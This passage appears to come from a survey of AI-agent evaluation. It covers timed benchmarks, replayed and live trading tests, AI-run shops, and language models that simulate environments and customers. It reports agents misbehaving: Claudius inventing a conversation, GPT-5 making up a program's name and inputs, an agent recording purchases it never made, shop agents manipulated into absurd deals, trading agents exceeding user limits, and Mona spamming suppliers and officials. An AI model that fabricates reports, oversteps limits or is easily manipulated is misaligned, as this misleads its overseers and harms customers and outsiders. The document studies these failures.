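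*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, such as email, calendar and taxis, on a platform called Agents Research Environments. Its events are scripted, not recorded, and some happen regardless of what the agent does. The time a model takes to answer counts as simulated time, but when the agent chooses to wait, the clock jumps from event to event. One group of tasks tests timing. For example, the agent has to message some colleagues and order a taxi if nobody has replied after three minutes. It must place the order no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

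More reasoning helped GPT-5 with ordinary tasks and hurt it on these:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Ordinary multi-step tasks | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the model's thinking time, GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0% to 34.4% on the timed tasks and overtook Claude Sonnet 4, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Both models are now old, and counting thinking time would lower a faster model's score less, but any comparison that pauses the clock while models think favours those that think for longer.

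Games let researchers vary the time pressure in steps. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the Real-Time Reasoning Gym from Stanford SALT Lab, which has three games where the agent crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards food or cooks with a partner. The game advances each time the model has produced a fixed number of tokens, and the researchers increase the time pressure by lowering that number from 32,000 to 4,000. If the agent hasn't answered before the game advances, the game applies a default action, such as moving the snake straight ahead.

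An agent that finished its reasoning before acting saw its score fall from 0.92 to 0.05 (1 is the best score seen) as the steps got shorter. An agent that always answered within the step handled the shorter steps, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. Wen and colleagues then ran a slow and a fast model side by side and let the fast one read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. The score of this combination fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under the same time pressure.

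Counting tokens makes the test repeatable on any hardware. On the service that Wen and colleagues used, a token took about 0.047 seconds, so even the shortest step lasted around three minutes. A person would find these games extremely slow. The count also does not reflect differences in speed between models, and Wen and colleagues advise against using it to compare models.

Part of the weakness comes from training. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on versions of Snake and Frogger that wait for each move. It lost at least 97% of its reward when the time allowed per step fell from 400 tokens to 50. They trained another copy on a running clock, with new observations arriving while it reasoned and the pace rising gradually. For the same reduction in time, this copy lost 18% of its reward on the kinds of task it had trained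 on and 31% on a new kind.

Schneider and colleagues also point out that a real-time world that changes slowly enough behaves like one that pauses until the agent acts. By that standard, ReLiveGym's paused clock is fine for the daily digest, but it probably overstates the performance of agents that have to act a minute before a price moves.

### Paying to watch

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can wait in real time. Its 100 tasks use ten imitation websites, where scripted events unfold over ten minutes. A typical task is to watch a share price and tell the user when it reaches $500. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. An agent that claimed success just before time ran out could pass many of the other tasks, but it would fail these.

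GPT-5.4 had either a sleep tool or a tool called wait_for, which checks the page every second and consults the model only about what has changed. The tasks also ran at a quarter of the speed, so some took up to 40 minutes.

| | Sleep, 10 minutes | wait_for, 10 minutes | Sleep, 40 minutes | wait_for, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 68 | 75 | 56 | 69 |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
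| Median reaction time | 42 seconds | 52 seconds | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

Agents with the sleep tool often slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, so their cost grew roughly in line with the length of the wait. In the longer tasks, they failed mostly because they gave up too early. ReLiveGym's agents had the opposite problem, sleeping for days, so whether agents sleep too long or too briefly seems to depend on the task and the harness.

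SentinelBench can't easily skip uneventful stretches as a replay does, because web browsers rely on the real time to check security certificates and run animations. Its key events also happen at random times, so an agent can't plan around a known date the way Terra planned around the employment report.

### Prices that don't react

The main objection to replay is that the agent's actions don't change the recorded data. Share trading is a good test of how much this matters. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 13 models $100,000 and replayed 82 trading days from March to June 2025. Each day the agent saw the opening share prices of 20 large American companies, recent news, its holdings and its trades from the past week, then chose what to buy, sell or keep. Its orders went through at the recorded opening price.

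The agent's trades therefore affect only its own portfolio. A purchase changes how many shares and how much cash the agent has the next day, but not the next day's price.

Filling every order at the recorded price is a fair approximation when the trades are small. An agent that spreads $100,000 over some of the most heavily traded shares in the world would hardly move their prices. The approximation fails for large orders or thinly traded markets. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares at $10.00, another 1,000 at $10.10 and a third 1,000 at $10.20. An order for 100 shares costs $10.00 a share, which matches the recorded price. An order for 3,000 costs $30,300, but the replay would charge $30,000. The best average return in StockBench was 2.5% over four months, so an error of 1% on each large trade could easily decide whether a strategy looks profitable. The record also leaves out how other traders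 would respond to the order, such as by raising their prices when they notice it.

Many copies of one agent can cause the same problem even if each trades small amounts, because they may all buy at once. Outside finance, ReLiveGym's popularity task works only because nobody on Reddit sees the agent's recommendations. If a website displayed them, they would attract comments, which would help make the recommendations come true. ReLiveGym's broker task avoids this problem because trades follow a fixed schedule and the agent only manages the account.

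StockBench replays the same four months in every run, a weakness that small trades don't fix. Eight of the 13 models earned more than the 0.4% return from buying equal amounts of all 20 shares and holding them, although Chen and colleagues write in their summary that most models struggled to beat this baseline. The margins were small compared with the noise. Kimi K2 averaged 1.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Its average return was −4.6% with a list of five shares and 3.2% with ten. All 13 models also had a smaller worst fall than the baseline's 15.2%, but they started in cash while the baseline invested everything on the first day, and holding some cash alone softens a fall. Repeating the runs averages out the model's randomness, but only replaying other periods would show whether a cautious agent was skilful or just suited to that spring.

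Testers can make recorded data respond to the agent's actions, as MerchantBench does by adjusting recorded demand for the agent's price. They must then assume how large the response is, as they would in a simulated business. Live trading doesn't require this assumption, but the same day can't be rerun for another agent ("Live markets and real shops").

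## Live markets and real shops

When an agent runs a real shop or trades in a real market, testers don't need to model how people respond, because real people are responding. The agent can't have memorised the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. Problems also arise that a test designer would be unlikely to include. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI shopkeeper that was ready to fix a price for a large quantity of onions in January, until a member of staff pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

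### A shop in an office

The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was at first Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web, keep notes and ask staff at Andon Labs, which ran the experiment with Anthropic, to restock the shelves. The customers and their money were real, but the wholesaler was simulated. The agent's emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

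Claudius, the agent running the shop, lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others asked for them too, and Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that employees made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

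On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this behavior.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent now had customer records, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which was among the most effective changes. By December 2025 the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weekly losses had become rare.

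A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

Anthropic kept changing the set-up, so the better results can't be credited to any one change. The customers' behavior also changed, as staff grew tired of pressing for deals. In a simulated shop, a tester could have given the old model the new tools and rerun it on the same seed.

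### Seven machines, a store and a café

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Six different models had run the machines, which had taken more than $14,000 from over 500 users by late August 2025. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in to help.

Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" in which it offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit itself. It also agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent cancelled happy-hour orders only after a customer questioned the finances and it had asked Andon Labs for advice. In another case, GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled Amazon shopping carts. When questioned, it made up the program's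 name and inputs.

On most days several of these customers tried to trick the agent, and Andon Labs accepts that this makes the test less realistic. The record is therefore better evidence of how agents cope with manipulation than of how they would run a shop for ordinary customers.

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson has since become much more positive. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says he doubts humans could do much better than the agent at Anthropic, but no person ran a matching machine for comparison. In a trial with about 25 Fortune journalists, another Andon Labs agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the event.

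Larger businesses have done worse. Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent running on Claude, $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. After five months, $60,000 was left, according to the SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. In Stockholm, a café run by a Gemini agent called Mona started with $21,000. It had made just over $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

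New shops and cafés often lose money at first, so these balances alone don't show that the agents managed badly. Mona's orders are better evidence of bad management, since it bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff. An Andon Labs employee quoted in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) thinks Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its limited context.

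### Return and risk

Trading allows a fairer comparison of agents than shopkeeping because many can face the same prices on the same day. Ranking them requires measuring risk as well as profit.

The return is the change in a portfolio's value divided by its starting value. The maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a share of the peak. The Sortino ratio, which StockBench uses, divides the average return above a target r* by the downside deviation, a measure that counts only returns below the target:

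Sortino ratio = (average r − r*) / √[(1/T) × Σ min(0, rₜ − r*)²]

Suppose share prices rise by 10%, fall by 10% and rise by 10% again. One portfolio starts with $100, all in shares. The other starts with $100 but is rebalanced each day to keep half its value in cash. The target is zero.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Return | Maximum drawdown | Sortino ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in shares | $110 | $99 | $108.90 | 8.9% | 10% | 0.58 |
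| Half in cash | $105 | $99.75 | $104.74 | 4.7% | 5% | 0.58 |

For the first portfolio, the average daily return is 3.33% and the downside deviation is √(10²/3), or 5.77%, so the ratio of the two is 0.58. The second portfolio keeps half its money in cash, which halves both numbers and leaves the ratio unchanged. A ranking by return would put the first portfolio well ahead, although both hold the same shares and neither involves any skill. If each day's price change had gone the other way, the first would have lost 10.9% and the second 5.2%.

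The two live benchmarks below use the Sharpe ratio instead. It subtracts the return on a risk-free investment from the average return, then divides the result by the standard deviation of all returns, so an unusually large gain also counts as risk.

### Live prices, simulated trades

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each agent saw current prices, recent news and its own holdings, then decided what percentage of its money to put into each asset. One portfolio could hold cash and shares in 15 large American companies, and the other covered ten yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, a prediction market.

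All 21 models made money on shares, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. They most likely all gained because share prices rose, but the results table has no buy-and-hold portfolio for comparison. On Polymarket, only four models made money, and the worst lost 57.6%. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost 33.7% on Polymarket. Across the 21 models, Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost unrelated.

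Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents' timing helped by recalculating each day's return with the holdings from several days earlier. On Polymarket, using the older holdings lowered returns by about 2%, which suggests that the agents made some use of fresh news. For shares, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03%, so there is little sign that daily decisions helped.

Agent Market Arena, from Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, separates the model from the agent framework, meaning the harness with its roles, memory and decision rules. One framework imitates a trading firm whose analysts and researchers debate each trade, and another a hedge fund staffed by imitations of famous investors. The experiment combined four frameworks with five models, all now old. Each day, from August to September 2025, every agent received prices and a news summary and chose to buy,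 sell or hold each of four assets. The daily return is

rₜ = wₜ × (Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁)/Pₜ₋₁

where P is the price and w is 1 for buy, −1 for sell and 0 for hold. A sale is therefore a bet that the price will fall. The paper describes holding as keeping the current position, but under this formula, an agent that bought Tesla once and then held would earn nothing after the first day.

| Asset | Buy and hold | Best agent | Agents that beat buy and hold, of 20 |
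|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.9% | 40.8% | 0 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 23.7% | 16 |
| Bitcoin | 0.7% | 5.0% | 2 |
| Ethereum | 18.6% | 39.7% | 5 |

In Qian and colleagues' tests, agents outperformed buying and holding in 23 of 80 cases, mostly on the one asset that fell. This doesn't support their conclusion that agents consistently do so. All five successes on Ethereum came from the hedge-fund framework. On each of the four assets, that framework's returns were exactly the same with all five models. The models would have had to make practically identical decisions for two months, so the framework may not have used their answers, and the five successes should probably count as one.

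Their finding that the framework mattered more than the model holds up better. On Tesla, average returns ranged from −29% to 25% across frameworks, but only from −10% to 3% across models. Without the hedge-fund framework, the gap is narrower, with returns ranging from −7% to 25% across frameworks and from −4% to 14% across models. The model could still matter a great deal within one framework. The trading-firm agent lost 38.7% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

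Both benchmarks use live information but simulate the trades. The live information rules out memorised answers, but the trades don't affect prices, which is the other main weakness of replay.

### Thousands of agents with users' money

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on two fleets of agents that their company operated. In the first, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts called vaults, each with an agent that traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes. The agents all used the same Qwen3 model. Over 21 days in February and March 2026, the agents made 7.5 million model calls and about 300,000 transactions, paying a 2.3% fee on each trade. Only 16.2% of vaults finished with a profit.

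The agents often bought or sold at about the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes. Because these were real trades, a rush of orders could change the price later buyers paid, which the two benchmarks can't show.

The second fleet had at least 500 user-created agents between June and August 2026, about 100 of them active at a time. Most started with an imaginary $10,000 and traded at live prices, while a few used real money. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and allow leverage. At five times leverage, a 1% price move changes the agent's stake by 5%. If losses use up most of the stake, the exchange liquidates (closes) the position.

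Neither fleet showed an ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. In the second fleet, 41% of completed trades over four days made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. That fleet lost about $217,000 in under two months, and would still have lost $148,000 without fees. Its results with real accounts might have been worse, because the simulated accounts paid no financing charges, always traded at the current price and faced liquidation later than real ones would.

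The interface had a large effect on what the agents did. Users set a risk slider from 1 to 5, and each step raised leverage by about 0.4 times the stake. The agents also saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. They bought the third asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list, although the two were otherwise similar. This comparison is Barton and colleagues' best evidence of cause and effect. The evidence from sliders and instructions is weaker because users chose these themselves, and cautious users may differ from bold ones in other ways.

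Written instructions were less reliable. In the first fleet, the sliders limited what a user's written strategy could do, but in the second, agents often followed the text and traded far more than the slider allowed. When a prompt asked agents to state how far the price could move before liquidation, those that did chose the same position sizes and were liquidated more often, in 5.8% of cases compared with 1.2%. Median leverage was five times the stake in both the calmest and the most volatile markets.

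In a recalculation of past trades, automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved results by an average of 0.39% per position, but none of the 16 exit rules tested made the fleet profitable.

### One history

Live results can depend on very small differences. When Barton and colleagues ran identical agents 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other gained $21. In two more pairs, one agent gained $17 while the other lost $38, and one gained $9 while the other lost $75. Nobody can replay those weeks with the same traders to find out which result was typical.

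Adding more agents doesn't solve this, because they all depend on the same market. Barton and colleagues found that treating trades from the same day as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. They therefore count market days, of which LiveTradeBench has only 50, however many models take part. Annualising such a short period can also produce absurd numbers. Agent Market Arena's 46.9% gain on Tesla over two months becomes an annual return of 962%. ("What runs cost and how many are needed" deals with sample sizes.)

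A model released later can't be tested under the same live conditions as earlier ones, and two shops can't have the same customers. Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both versions of Claudius while its own machines were mostly profitable. According to Slashdot, the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. A ranking of models by profits from different offices would therefore partly reflect differences between the customers.

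A single live run can still prove that a failure is possible, including one from a trick no designer had thought of. Andon Labs' agents saw only the names of Slack users, so customers copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to offer MacBooks for $5 each. A run with real money also shows the profit after all actual costs, including those a designer would have forgotten, but it can't show whether the same agent would make that profit again.

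### Who pays for the mistakes

Some of the people affected never agreed to take part. Mona sent suppliers repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders. It also applied to the Stockholm police for an outdoor seating permit and included a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police returned the sketch for revision. Willison (2026), a software developer, considers it unethical to use up people's time this way. He wants a human to approve any action that affects outsiders.

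Employees face a more serious risk, because an agent that forgets its own rules could treat two workers differently for the same behaviour. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of an attendance policy it had written and forgotten. A human manager might well have dismissed the worker too. Andon Labs is the shop workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, which limits the harm.

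A test can still be informative when a person must approve the agent's actions. A person had to approve each purchase, so nobody received a $5 MacBook, but the record still shows what the agent agreed to. Requiring approval for emails too would protect suppliers and officials from the agent's mistakes, but testers would no longer learn how those people respond to them.

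## Language models that simulate the environment

A tester can have a second language model play a supplier or an official to see how such a person might respond to an agent, without taking up a real person's time. A language model can also simulate a whole workplace. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 kinds of work, including emergency triage, customs processing and nuclear reactor alerts, most of which had no public test environment. Each simulated workplace consists of four pieces of text: the rules, a list of tools, a starting state and notes on what each part of the state means. A language model reads them and answers the agent's tool calls.

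Rare situations take little extra work to simulate, because the tester can describe them instead of programming them. To test how agents handle faults, Hu and colleagues added a few rules telling the simulator to return occasional errors or leave out some of the data. They report an average success rate of 67.5% without faults, 62.6% with visible errors and 53.4% when data was missing with no error shown.

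The simulator can also be a small model. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a free one with 8 billion parameters. The model receives the history, the agent's tool call and a list of tools, and returns a result and a grade of −1, 0 or 1. This saves a lot of programming, but a single misinterpretation by the model can make both the result and the grade wrong.

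### A person, a tool or the whole world

A language model can take over different amounts of the environment:

- A person, such as a customer. The model writes what the customer says, while ordinary code keeps the orders and refunds.
- A tool's response. The agent asks to send an email, and the model writes the confirmation that a real email program would return.
- The next state of the whole environment. The model does the work of the transition function f, using the state xₜ and the action aₜ to produce xₜ₊₁ and the next observation.

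Computing the state leaves a language model much less room for error than playing a person, because a stock count has only one correct value, while a customer can phrase a complaint in many acceptable ways. (The dispute over Vending-Bench's suppliers, in "Simulated businesses", was about playing people.) OccuBench's simulator writes the tools' responses and must also track the state, using only the starting state and the conversation so far.

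Early work used language models mainly to simulate tools. In *ToolAlpaca* (2023), language models played the user, the assistant and the tool to generate training examples. ToolEmu, by Ruan and colleagues, applied the idea to safety testing. Building a safe copy of every tool an agent might misuse was slow and expensive, so ToolEmu had a language model make up each tool's results from its description. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives ToolEmu's false-positive rate as 31.2%, meaning about three in ten of the failures it flagged were not valid. The same survey found that benchmarks with more realistic environments tend to report more unsafe behaviour for similar risks. Emulated tools may therefore miss real dangers as well as raise false alarms.

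### Checking a simulator against real code

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately a model can compute the next state. It uses 400 tool calls recorded in 167 small programs, such as a fund manager's records or a phone login system. For each call, the model gets the full state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code. It must predict the tool's reply and list every change to the state. The test applies those changes and compares the result with what happened when the real code ran.

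The seven models predicted the new state correctly in 32.5% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 42.3% (Qwen3.5-397B) of cases, and GPT-5.4 scored 42.0%. With reasoning turned on, the range was 39.0% to 43.5%. These scores overstate how well the models predict changes, because a quarter of the calls changed nothing and a simulator that always predicted "no change" would score 25%. On the calls that did change something, the models scored between 10% and 23% without reasoning.

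Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes. The table shows the range across the seven models for some of these.

| Changes made by the call | Correct reply | Correct new state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57–69% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 27–95% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 33–93% | 22–39% |
| 5 | 27–87% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 11–89% | 6–24% |
| 12 | 23–56% | 0–10% |

The small recovery at seven changes probably comes from calls that repeat one simple change, such as blocking consecutive dates in a calendar. Models did worst when a call made several different changes. Checking a one-time password, for example, required five changes, including the time of the check. Qwen found all five but gave a time 34 seconds off, so its answer counted as wrong.

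No model could have known the exact time, which ordinary code could supply. But values like this appeared in only 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so they don't explain most of the errors.

Some models also invented rules. When a call added three wildlife sightings, DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected valid latitudes. In a real test, the agent would probably have lost marks for the simulators' mistakes.

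The models often gave a correct reply but got the state wrong. For four of them, this happened in at least half of the failures on calls with three or more changes. The agent would see a normal confirmation and have no reason to suspect a problem until a later step depended on the missing change.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 examples. It scored 45.3%, higher than any of the seven larger models, but got only 2% right on calls with five changes.

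Newer models are better, but far from reliable. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur et al., 2026) gives 20 models the history of an interaction and asks for the environment's next response. GPT-6 Astra got 49.57% of 1,632 tasks right, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13%. Several Claude models scored low partly because they refused many of the tasks. Average success was 43.49% when the action changed nothing and 5.10% when the action affected objects it didn't name. Most of these harder tasks also depended on an event more than 40 turns earlier, so memory may explain part of the drop. On the 952 tasks with both difficulties, Astra scored 33.5%, compared with a median of 2.2% for the other models.

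### How errors build up

EnvSimBench and GlobeBench both start each prediction from a correct state or history. In a closed loop, the simulator has to continue from its own earlier output. If it makes an error in 2% of steps, the chance of completing 50 steps without one is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364, or about 36%.

For a 90% chance of 50 error-free steps, the error rate would have to be about 0.2% per step.

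This calculation assumes that every step has the same 2% risk of error, regardless of errors at other steps. In practice, errors may be concentrated in a few difficult runs. If one run in ten had an error rate of 20% per step and the rest had no errors, the average would still be 2%, but at least 90% of runs would be error-free. An early error can also cause more errors later, which makes imperfect runs worse but doesn't change the chance of an error-free run.

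*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) found signs of both effects. Four models predicted 40 consecutive responses from small programs, such as a bank ledger or a shopping cart, after a change to the code or data. DeepSeek V4-Flash got 75.1% of responses right when it could see the correct earlier responses, but 57.5% when it saw its own predictions instead. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 75.1% would produce a perfect run about once in 100,000 attempts. DeepSeek had three perfect runs out of 255, so some scenarios must have been much easier than others.

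The other three models had no perfect runs, and their first error typically came at the second or third response. These were fairly inexpensive models, mostly with reasoning turned off. Reasoning raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the responses affected by the change from 62.3% to 81.1%, but only when the prompt included the correct earlier responses. When the prompt left out all earlier responses to the 40 calls, its accuracy with reasoning was 34.5%.

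Specialised simulators can do much better in simple worlds. *From Word to World* (2025) reports consistency of 91% to 96% for models trained on three structured text worlds, meaning that action sequences that worked in the simulator usually worked in the original world too. The simulators drifted in more open-ended worlds, but drifted less when given some real observations.

The effect of drift depends on what the test measures. Suppose a simulated shop receives 20 units, but the simulator leaves them out of the stock count. The agent sees an empty shelf and sensibly orders 20 more. If the simulator later adds the first delivery back, the agent appears to have overstocked. A wrong colour in the product description, however, might not affect the score. Tracking stock and cash in ordinary code would prevent the stock error.

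### Simulated customers and real ones

A model that plays a customer has less to keep track of, but it still has to behave like a customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Both groups played customers, following the same instructions and dealing with the same GPT-5.2 agent.

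The simulators were more uniform and cooperative than people. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. They used polite phrases in 15.3%, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. When asked for identification, one person returning an air purifier gave only a name and a postcode. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. People were also more likely to complain when something went wrong, while simulators tended to suggest another approach.

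Such customers are easier to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the instructions.

Simulators also often graded the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 gave it a higher overall score and rated it as more human-like by more than half the length of the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

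The human results aren't a perfect standard either. The participants were pretending to be customers, and Zhou and colleagues removed conversations with role-playing they judged to be poor. Real customers may be more difficult. The success rates come from an automatic check of the database, and people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check.

Asking a model to act less perfectly doesn't necessarily make it behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

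Training may be part of the cause. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked 45 models, all now old, to predict how groups of people had answered survey questions. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where most people agreed, but made them worse where opinions varied. A model trained this way may tend to simulate one typical customer, though survey answers are only indirect evidence about conversations.

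### Changing only the simulator

The choice of simulator can affect an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of more than 3 points, so chance may account for some of the gap. If a company tested two agents with different simulated customers, it could easily mistake a gap of this size for an improvement in the agent.

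Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated customers with people in four countries, using 18 of the tasks. With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Part of the narrowing between the two groups is expected, because with only five attempts per task, chance makes some tasks look harder or easier than they are.

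A single simulated customer can also hide differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and human results, averaged over levels of difficulty, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

### What would justify using one

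Despite these problems, Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents. An error that raises every agent's score by 10 points doesn't change their ranking. Recruiting hundreds of people to test each new version would also be impractical.

*GAUGE* (2026) reran tests of 25 agents with GPT-5.4 playing the user instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average success changed, but the order of the agents stayed broadly the same. The rank correlation was 0.93 across all 25 agents but only 0.51 among the 11 best. A simulator may therefore be good enough to reject weak agents but not to choose between strong ones.

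In OccuBench, Hu and colleagues found that simulators that were capable enough ranked 85.7% of pairs of agents the same way. But agreement between simulators can't show that either resembles the real workplace. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes a similar point about graders, who may agree perfectly about a distorted conversation. OccuBench also found that a good agent isn't necessarily a good simulator, since GPT-5.2 ranked first as an agent but produced the worst simulations.

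The evidence needed depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Agent A is better than agent B | The same order with several simulators, and with people or the real system on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks |
| The agent will satisfy 75% of customers | Tests with people like those it will serve |
| The agent can make a certain dangerous mistake | One recorded case, with a check that the real tools would have allowed it |
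| The agent can run a system for 50 steps | Runs of at least 50 steps in which the simulator uses its own output and real code confirms the values that affect the score |

Testers can check a simulated tool by comparing its responses with the real tool's. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checks its simulated version of Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. The failures matter because a simulator based only on the documentation tended to return generic error messages instead of the app's own. Before comparing responses, *MCP-Persona* recreates the real app's state, so a missing user account doesn't count as an error in the simulator's logic. Its simulated tools run on code, but the same check would work for tools simulated by a language model.

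Using a language model to simulate a whole environment is harder to justify. If real code can check each step, testers could often run that code instead and avoid the simulator's errors. The simulator is most useful where no such code exists, as in many of OccuBench's jobs, but there testers can't check it this way. Experts could review samples of its responses, and testers could compare it with records of real work. Without such checks, a high score shows only that the agent can handle the simulator's version of the job.

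## Whether behaviour in a testbed carries over to deployment

Testbed builders disagree about how well simulated results predict performance in deployment. Andon Labs expects models to manage entire businesses soon, and offers Vending-Bench 2 as a measure of the long-run coherence they will need. On that view, a score is a rough forecast of deployed performance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that a high leaderboard rank isn't the same as reliability in deployment. The most sceptical position is that a score describes only how an agent handles one simulator.

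Skill and conduct may also carry over to different degrees. For example, an agent might earn far less in a real shop than in a simulated one but lie to suppliers just as often.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Liu and colleagues define the simulation-to-reality gap of an agent π as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψₛ is the agent's result on some measure in simulation and ψᵣ its result on the same measure in the real environment. In the customer-service experiment described under "Language models that simulate the environment", G was as high as 14.2 points.

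The gap can come from four parts of the loop:

| Part | In the testbed | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Customers write in English | Customers write in Chinese, but the tools accept only English values |
| Action | Each tool has a distinct purpose | Several tools overlap, and some share a name |
| Transition | Every tool call works at once | Calls time out or return half the data |
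| Reward | One point for a correct result | The same result, minus fees and the cost of waiting |

Liu and colleagues give measurements for the first row. When requests were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, then copied a Chinese word into a field that needed an English one. All five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although they have presumably seen much less Igbo, so unfamiliarity with the language can't fully explain the errors.

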